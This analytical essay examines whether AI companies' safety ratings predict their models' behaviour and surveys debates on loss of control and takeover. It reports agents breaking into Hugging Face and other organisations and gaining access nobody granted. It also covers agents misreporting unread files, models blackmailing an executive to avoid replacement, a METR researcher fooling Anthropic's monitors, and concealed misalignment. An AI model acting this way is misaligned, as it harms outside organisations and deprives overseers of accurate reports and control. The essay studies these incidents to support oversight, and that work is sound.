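Robinson thinks stronger incentives have to come from outside. So far, the direct costs of the July breach look small for a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI says that searching its records for other unintended activity by its agents costs more than $500,000 a day, or about $180 million over a full year. That is less than 0.5% of its annualised revenue as of August. The delay to its largest training run may well have cost much more, but OpenAI has not published a figure.

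## Do company safety ratings predict how models behave?

If careful developers keep better control of their systems, then across the whole industry, and not only at OpenAI and Anthropic, companies with better safety practices should tend to have better-behaved models. Several groups now rate these practices and others test the models, so the two can be compared, but the comparison provides only limited evidence.

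### What the ratings measure

The broadest rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, and seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The overall score is the average of the six grades on the US grade-point scale, where 4.0 is an A.

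*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores only the safety policies that 12 companies had published. The study, done for the research nonprofit SaferAI, uses 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Company | Future of Life Institute | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% |
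| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | No policy to rate |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No policy to rate |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No policy to rate |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No policy to rate |

The five companies with both ratings rank in nearly the same order on each, with only Google DeepMind and Meta swapped. This agreement would be more reassuring if the institute had not borrowed SaferAI's criteria for one of its six areas.

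SaferAI scores companies only on their documents, so a company earns credit for promising a process even if the process is poor or the company doesn't follow it. xAI scored 22% for identifying risks, the same as Google DeepMind, partly because its policy described concrete threat scenarios. Yet Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's draft policy contained limits on dangerous capabilities, that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits on hacking, and that the final version left the limits out. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%, and SaferAI had helped write its policy.

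Only five of the 37 headings in the Future of Life Institute's index record what the models have done: four sets of benchmark results and a list of major incidents. All five belong to the area of current harms, which has nine headings. They would have made up about 9% of the overall score (five-ninths of one-sixth) if the experts had weighted the headings equally, but each expert chose their own weights. Many of the other headings concern real practices, such as letting outsiders test a model before release, but the experts knew about these mostly from what the companies had published or written in a survey. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and that its method may undervalue safety culture.

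A low grade can therefore mean that a company has bad practices or just that it disclosed little. Alibaba's model had the highest average score of the eight companies with results on HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark of harmful answers, but Alibaba got an F for risk assessment because the experts found little or nothing to assess. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it didn't return the survey, although the experts also counted Grok's sexualised images against it. One of the 37 headings is whether a company has endorsed the institute's own call to prohibit the development of superintelligence for now, so that heading partly measures agreement with the institute.

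### METR's look inside four companies

METR came much closer to measuring practice. For its Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how the companies used them. METR mainly examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

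According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. The Hugging Face breach in July fits that forecast fairly well.

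METR also tested one company's defences directly. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitoring software with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, which stood in for a model's chain of thought, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same. Nobody could have learned any of this from Anthropic's published policies, which earned the top score in both ratings.

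METR's conclusions apply to the four companies jointly, so they provide no ranking to compare with the index. Even if they did, four companies would be too few to show a relationship, because two unrelated rankings of four companies agree perfectly by chance one time in 24.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which names companies, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. In 25 the agent both overstepped its task and deceived somebody, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

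METR found 18 of the cases in its own tests, and companies shared two anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, with 21 from Anthropic, three from OpenAI and none from Google or Meta. Anthropic has the best safety rating, and its high count very probably reflects fuller reporting rather than worse behaviour by its models. It describes such incidents in the long reports it publishes with its models, and other companies mostly don't. METR warns that it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies kept to themselves or never noticed.

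### Ranking the companies on both

A fair comparison needs the same test for every company's models. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few recent examples. The researchers asked agents to review a collection of files, for instance to decide whether a payments service was ready for release, and to report how they had done the review. The collections were small enough for every model to read in full, and the researchers did not pressure the agents to lie. They then checked the record of each run to see which files the agent had opened.

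In 68% of runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80% of those runs, its report was misleading because it either claimed that the agent had read everything or didn't mention the gap. Such reports matter for control because people who supervise many agents depend heavily on what the agents tell them, although misreporting is far less serious than breaking out of a sandbox. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the faults the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

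Seven of the nine rated companies had models in this test. The table pools each company's models and ranks the companies by how honest their models were about incomplete work, from most to least.

| Company | Rank in the index | Misleading reports | Rank on honesty | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 73.0% | 2 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 93.6% | 7 | 25 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 85.0% | 5 | 4 |
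| Z.ai | 4 | 65.8% | 1 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 5 | 82.5% | 4 | 1 |
| xAI | 6 | 75.6% | 3 | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 85.1% | 6 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation summarises the last column as a single number, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. It equals 1 − 6*D*/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of companies and *D* is the sum of the squared differences. Here *D* is 50, so the correlation is 1 − 300/336, or about 0.11. Counting misleading reports as a share of all runs, instead of only the incomplete ones, gives a correlation of exactly zero.

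The observed correlation of 0.11 is weak evidence that ratings are useless, because it comes from only seven companies. With that few, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, meaning that unrelated rankings would produce one at least that strong, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. The true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.8. If it were 0.39, the strength of the link between work groups' safety climate and their accidents in other industries, a test on seven companies would reach significance only about one time in ten. Researchers would need about 50 companies to have an 80% chance, and fewer than 50 build models like these.

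The figures have flaws of their own. Google's Gemini refused three of the five tasks on security grounds, so its result comes from only 40 runs on the other two. Without Google, the correlation is 0.26. The researchers refined their tasks by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic. Alibaba and DeepSeek were represented only by smaller models.

Models from the same company also differ a great deal, and a single company grade cannot predict those differences. Among Anthropic's models, the misleading share ranged from 59% for Opus 5 to 83% for Sonnet 5, a gap nearly as wide as that between the best and worst companies. When Anthropic released an automated audit called Petri in October 2025, two OpenAI models were near opposite ends of the 13 tested: GPT-5 had one of the lowest scores for misaligned behaviour and GPT-4o had one of the highest.

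The Future of Life Institute also gave its experts evidence from several other tests, which allow the same calculation. A positive correlation means that models from higher-rated companies behaved better.

| Test | What the model has to do | Companies | Correlation | Needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming | Resist attackers who try to misuse it | 7 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| MASK | Not lie under pressure | 8 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
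| Machiavelli | Not deceive others in text games | 8 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| TextQuests | Not do wanton harm in text games | 8 | −0.14 | 0.74 |

Unrelated rankings would match as closely as in the first result, in either direction, only about once in 360 tries, so running several tests is unlikely to explain it. The ratings seem to be related to how well a company defends its models against outsiders. They are much less clearly related to what the models do of their own accord, which bears more directly on loss of control.

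Even the first result should be interpreted cautiously, because the experts could see these figures when they graded the companies. The benchmarks should have had little direct effect on the overall score, but a bad result may have influenced an expert's view of a company. Wealth may also partly explain the result, since the highest-rated companies are among the richest and protecting a model from attackers takes money.

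Different test conditions might change how the companies rank. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven freely downloadable models in about 39,000 short episodes, changing one condition at a time. In one task, the models filled in records such as tax forms from a set of facts. They distorted 1.2% of the records on average, but 24.8% when the prompt also implied a preferred way of reporting that didn't match the facts. In another task, the models could use an approved tool or a risky one they had been warned against. In 18 of 21 comparisons, they used the risky tool more when the approved one had failed permanently than when it was temporarily unavailable. Raising the stakes had no consistent effect.

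OpenAI's agents fit this pattern, since they mostly turned to the message board when they couldn't solve a task. Qi and colleagues conclude that a rate of misbehaviour describes a model under a particular condition, and that researchers should always report the condition with the rate.

Developers' own tests don't fill the gap. *Gram* (2026), from Google, reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated runs that gave them a reason to commit sabotage, but it tested only Gemini. Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on models from six developers, and describes the results as what it finds when it actively looks for trouble. Such results are useful for discovering failures but poor for comparing companies, particularly as Anthropic is one of them. In Anthropic's best-known earlier experiments, from 2025, models from every major developer, including its own, sometimes blackmailed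 an executive who planned to replace them, but all of those models are now out of date.

METR put little weight on tests of this kind in its own report. Records of ordinary use would be more realistic. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Smyth et al., 2026) analyses 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and reports that 23% of the misbehaviour consisted of agents describing their own work inaccurately. But chat logs may not show everything an agent did, and users give different companies' agents different work, which makes the companies harder to compare.

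### Why the best-rated companies have the most known incidents

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, about seven weeks before OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. By the end of September, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, the four highest-rated of the nine companies, were publicly known to have broken into outside organisations. If ratings and break-ins were unrelated, the chance of those four being the top four would be 1 in 126. None of the other five companies appears to have reported a break-in, although the index mentions an incident in which Alibaba's agents acted without permission.

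Hardly anyone believes that good safety practices make incidents more likely, although the one statistically significant pattern in the incident record suggests it. The reasons to doubt it also apply to most comparisons of incident counts.

A company has to notice an incident before it can report it. In a hypothetical example, a careful company has 10 incidents, notices eight and publishes all eight, while a careless one has 40, notices eight and publishes two. The careful company then appears to have four times as many incidents as the careless one, when it actually had a quarter as many. Real comparisons have the same problem, because a company that has never searched its records the way Anthropic did has nothing to disclose.

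Differences in capability also make it harder to tell whether ratings predict behaviour. An agent can break into a company only if it is good at hacking, and the four companies with known break-ins build some of the most capable models. A weaker model may try just as often and fail, and failed attempts rarely make the news. Researchers could reduce this problem by counting attempts instead of successes, or by choosing tasks that don't depend on skill. For example, any model can report that it skipped some files, and Smyth and colleagues found that the more capable Claude and GPT models were no more or less honest about incomplete reviews than the weaker ones.

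Testers also often switch off some of a company's safeguards, as the UK AI Security Institute did in the test in which Mythos 5 misbehaved more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. This may be a sensible way to learn what a model tends to do, but the results don't reflect how good the disabled safeguards are. Tests of public products, meanwhile, leave out the unreleased models that companies use internally.

Better incident records would help more than better statistics. After the Hugging Face breach, METR called on companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.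 METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

Comparing incident logs also requires a denominator. Analysts can compare Waymo's cars with human drivers because they know how many miles each has driven. They could compare AI companies using a figure such as serious incidents per million hours of agent work, under the same standard of monitoring, but nobody can calculate that figure today.

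### Rules that try to reach safety culture

Legislators and regulators have begun to ask companies for some of this information, and in some cases to ask them to have a good safety culture. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". The code's examples include leaders explaining the safety policy to staff, employees being able to challenge decisions, and anonymous surveys showing that people feel comfortable raising concerns.

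The surveys are the most promising part, because psychologists have used the same method to study safety climate in other industries. If every company asked the same questions and published the answers, researchers could check whether poor results precede incidents or only follow them. But the code doesn't prescribe a common questionnaire. A survey also loses much of its value once a regulator starts to judge companies by it, because managers then have a reason to encourage favourable answers and employees who own shares have a reason to give them.

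California's frontier AI law, SB 53, focuses on reporting. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that breaking it can bring a fine of up to $1 million, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. OpenAI says it spends that much every two days searching its records for misbehaviour by its agents. The law also protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report internally. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days.

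The definition of such an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face breach would not have qualified on that ground. A model's deception of its developer to get round monitoring can also count, but only outside tests designed to provoke this and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. From 2027, state officials are due to publish yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports. The summaries will be anonymous and combined, so readers will not be able to use them to compare companies.

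Whistleblower reports would be hard to interpret even with names attached. A company with many reports may have serious problems, or its staff may trust the reporting system enough to use it. The index's experts had the same difficulty with DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some saw nothing to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation. A good policy is also weak evidence of how a company treats dissent. The experts thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was of reasonable quality, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

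Auditors could see information that surveys and filings leave out. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that they examine whole companies, with access to staff, governance records and figures on how each company divides its computing power. The computing figures would help settle arguments about priorities at OpenAI and Anthropic. The proposal has four levels of assurance: the lowest matches the best current practice, the second is a near-term goal for leading developers, and the top two are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out having been deceived by the company about something important only at the highest level.

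The proposal warns that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise". An auditor whose income depends on the company it inspects has a reason to go easy on it, and the company can look for a lenient auditor. The proposal suggests making auditors disclose their financial ties, imposing a waiting period on people who move between auditing and industry, and creating a body to audit the auditors, as the United States did for financial auditing. Each finding would also expire when the facts behind it change, which could happen within days at an AI company.

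The first large trial of this is about to start. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that the six companies in the White House accord had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety teams when their agents attacked outsiders, so whether a company has a safety team is one of the least informative things an auditor could record.

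Auditors would learn more by testing how a company responds, as METR's researcher did at Anthropic. They could plant a realistic alert during a training run, without warning the staff on call, and time how long somebody takes to stop it. A company could still prepare for such drills, but only by getting better at stopping its agents.

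## The argument that no organisation is competent enough

Drills can show which company stops its agents fastest, but that matters most if a better-run company is also less likely to cause a catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think good management would make a negligible difference to that risk. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that any developer who used current methods to build a superintelligence would lose control of it, however careful the developer was, and that everybody would die. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.

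### Why more care might not be enough

AI developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well. They can't reliably read the model's aims from those numbers, whereas an engineer who designs a bridge knows what each part is for. Soares compares this to breeding. In a talk described in The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), he imagined scientists who breed extremely intelligent crabs and plan to put them in charge of factories and weapons. A breeder can select crabs that behave well in a tank without learning how they would behave outside it.

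Yudkowsky and Soares argue that more testing doesn't solve this, because an AI with bad aims has good reason to behave only until it is strong enough to overpower people. Developers therefore have to trust methods that they have tried only on weaker systems. If those methods fail, nobody gets a second try, whereas Perrow's normal accidents leave survivors who can learn from them.

Other industries became safe largely by learning from failure. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that American aviation has averaged about one fatal accident a year over two decades, or one per 20 million flight hours. Investigators may write nearly 200 pages about a single crash.

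Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the risks that people in different fields accept. NASA allows at most a 1-in-270 chance of killing the crew on a launch. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave if the chance of a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. Dario Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale AI catastrophe at 10% to 25%, which is 27 to 68 times NASA's limit and at least 33,000 times Compton's. The comparison is loose, because Amodei was talking about the whole technology, not one Anthropic model. Even NASA has fallen far short of such a standard. Its older space shuttle programme lost the crew on two of 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

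Yudkowsky and Soares also accuse AI companies of not being "even mildly cautious or rigorous". This criticism is compatible with the claim that no amount of care would be enough, because a lack of care suggests that the companies haven't understood what they are attempting. Care also affects whether an organisation attempts the task at all. Compton was prepared to abandon the work, and on this view the most useful thing a competent AI company could do is recognise that it should stop.

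If every company has been careless, it is harder to prove that no organisation is competent enough, because their failures can't show that a careful one would fail too. The closest test cases are Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but their failures in 2026 involved avoidable mistakes, such as poor monitoring.

The claim is also limited in time. MIRI's *The Problem* predicts a catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, and Yudkowsky and Soares confine their claim to "anything like the current technical environment". They don't claim that the problem is impossible to solve, so a long enough delay could still help.

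### Control as ordinary safety engineering

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

One of their reasons is that a new method takes time to affect the world. Narayanan's slides on the essay distinguish between inventing a method, using it in products, and people adopting those products. If each stage is slow, no single moment decides the outcome, and organisations have time to find problems and adapt.

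Another objection is that capability and power are different. A very clever system can do little damage without accounts, money or machines, so developers can control it by limiting its access as well as by shaping its aims. A summary of *AI as Normal Technology* lists ways to do this, including audits, monitoring and circuit breakers, which halt a system when it behaves abnormally. Another way is "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access it needs for its task. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) notes that none of this requires a technical breakthrough.

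If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, differences between organisations matter a great deal, because companies can carry out all these measures well or badly. Their essay came out before the incidents of 2026, but critics who blame the Hugging Face breach on neglected engineering practices reason similarly. In *Fragments*, the software developer Martin Fowler (2026) compares the incidents to a virus escaping from a laboratory. In *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, Kahn (2026) writes that many security experts would treat AI agents like potentially rogue employees, with strict permissions and live monitoring of the network. He adds that companies don't need to read their employees' minds to guard against them.

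The comparison with employees is limited because a company doesn't normally have to guard against 1,200 employees who share discoveries within hours and know of flaws that the software's maker has missed. OpenAI's agents also gained access that nobody meant to give them, which shows that clever systems can use their capability to gain power. Lax security made this much easier, so the case doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor. But their argument is little help in deciding what to do if they are wrong about superintelligence.

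### Estimates that depend on care and time

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, put the chance of an AI takeover by 2040 at around 35% or 40% in *Ryan Greenblatt*, an August 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, but thought it plausible that fairly mundane work would be enough to prevent one. Companies would have to fix bad behaviour, check that the fixes had worked, and reveal enough for outsiders to check too. This would cost money and slow them down, and governments might need to intervene. Greenblatt finds it easy to imagine the situation being "totally manageable but brutally mismanaged in practice". In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that much of the risk comes from desperate, pessimistic scenarios, and that safety researchers had paid them too little attention.

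Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, which has proposed that the United States and China agree to spend about a decade developing AI slowly and openly. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he put the chance of total catastrophe under this plan at roughly 15%. Under current conditions, he thinks it more likely than not that AIs would turn on people. These are one person's estimates of outcomes that aren't identical, but they imply that care and time could remove most of the danger.

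However, these estimates don't show that one careful company would make much difference. The AI Futures Project also considers a plan in which the leading company gives up a lead of one to six months to work on safety. Scott Alexander's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes the resulting research as "rushed and inadequate". Alexander estimates that removing any one company would slow AI progress by less than 10%. Kokotajlo and his colleagues give their own international plan, or something like it, only a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

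### When effort makes a difference

These views differ mainly on how hard the problem is. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* says it is plausible that aligning roughly human-level AI will be trivial, and also plausible that it will be "fiendishly hard". How much a careful organisation helps depends heavily on which is true.

Suppose a new AI system has *n* faults, any of which would cause a catastrophe if the developer missed it. A careless developer catches each fault with probability 90%, and a careful one with probability 99%. If the faults are independent, their chances of catching all *n* are 0.9ⁿ and 0.99ⁿ.

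| Fatal faults | Careless developer is safe | Careful developer is safe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 9 points |
| 5 | 59% | 95% | 36 points |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 70 points |
| 100 | Almost 0% | 37% | 37 points |
| 500 | Almost 0% | 0.7% | 0.7 points |

Care matters most when the number of faults is moderate. With one fault, even the careless developer will probably be safe, and with 500, both developers will almost certainly fail. To have a 90% chance of safety with 500 faults, a developer could miss only about one fault in 4,700. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that the real problem demands roughly this level of reliability, and that no organisation comes close. In the earlier extension of the race model, their view means that competence, *k*, is near zero for everyone, so doubling it would achieve very little.

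Someone who doesn't know how hard the problem is still has good reason to prefer the careful developer. If 1, 20 and 500 faults are equally likely, the careless developer has a 34% chance of being safe and the careful one 60%. Someone would have to be fairly confident that the problem is either very easy or very hard to conclude that differences between companies hardly matter.

The example assumes that faults are independent, but a single blind spot could hide many of them. It also assumes that each developer's success rate stays the same as AI becomes more powerful, which is one of the main points in dispute.

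### Whether methods carry over to stronger systems

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* argues that developers who can't solve alignment can still catch and correct a misaligned model, much as bumpers keep a bowling ball out of the gutter.

Greenblatt describes how developers now test a model, notice bad behaviour, trace it to particular training tasks and change those tasks. He expects this process to become unreliable when models recognise tests and do work that people can't easily check. Training would then punish the cheating that people notice and reward the rest, which could teach a model to cheat only when it won't get caught.

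Using AI to check AI may help less than companies hope. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach depended on AI, and Kahn quotes Greenblatt's complaint that its analysis was "often missing key details". This weakens the case for relying on AI monitors, although raising an alarm is easier than explaining a complex attack.

An intermediate position is that current methods will work for a while. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander suggests that they might carry over reasonably well to AI at the level of the best human experts. If they didn't, guarded data centres and constant monitoring could still contain it. He doesn't expect either approach to work on superintelligence, so the plan is to pause at the human level and use the AIs at that level to study alignment. On this view, an organisation's competence matters a great deal up to a certain level of AI, and so does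 its willingness to stop there.

### Whether useful failures come first, and whether anyone acts on them

The incidents of 2026 suggest that AI may give some warning before a disaster. OpenAI's agents wrote down what they were doing, and their attack caused limited damage. But this doesn't show that every dangerous fault will be noticed early. When Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo why OpenAI couldn't learn from each such incident, he replied that some failures may stay hidden until it is too late. A capable AI could realise that it was misaligned and conceal this.

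Greenblatt had expected misbehaviour to become rarer but the worst cases to become more serious. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that events had roughly matched this, except for a recent rise in misbehaviour that he hadn't foreseen. He couldn't discuss the Hugging Face breach because he was still investigating it, but he said the UK institute's case had surprised him. If he is right about the trend, counting incidents could make companies look safer while the danger grows.

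Alexander also rejects the idea that the limited damage at Hugging Face is reassuring, comparing it to the light first rain of a hurricane. His argument is sound if AI keeps improving, which it has done quickly so far. But the argument doesn't establish how severe later failures will be.

The evidence on whether organisations learn from failures is mixed. OpenAI missed or misjudged several warnings before the breach, but paused some of its training afterwards. Altman said it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and that the industry might have to "pace" AI development. Alexander finds this discouraging, since Altman had long known the theory that predicted such an event. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky tends to respond to such events by saying that he has imagined them too often to be affected.

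Soon after the breach, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. According to Astral Codex Ten, Soares considered it too little, too late, while Kokotajlo became noticeably more optimistic.

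Greenblatt worries that companies will respond to each new incident by training away the visible behaviour, and that competition between the United States and China will discourage anyone from checking whether the underlying problem remains. He says companies currently reveal too little about their training for outsiders to tell a lasting fix from one that only makes the problem harder to see.
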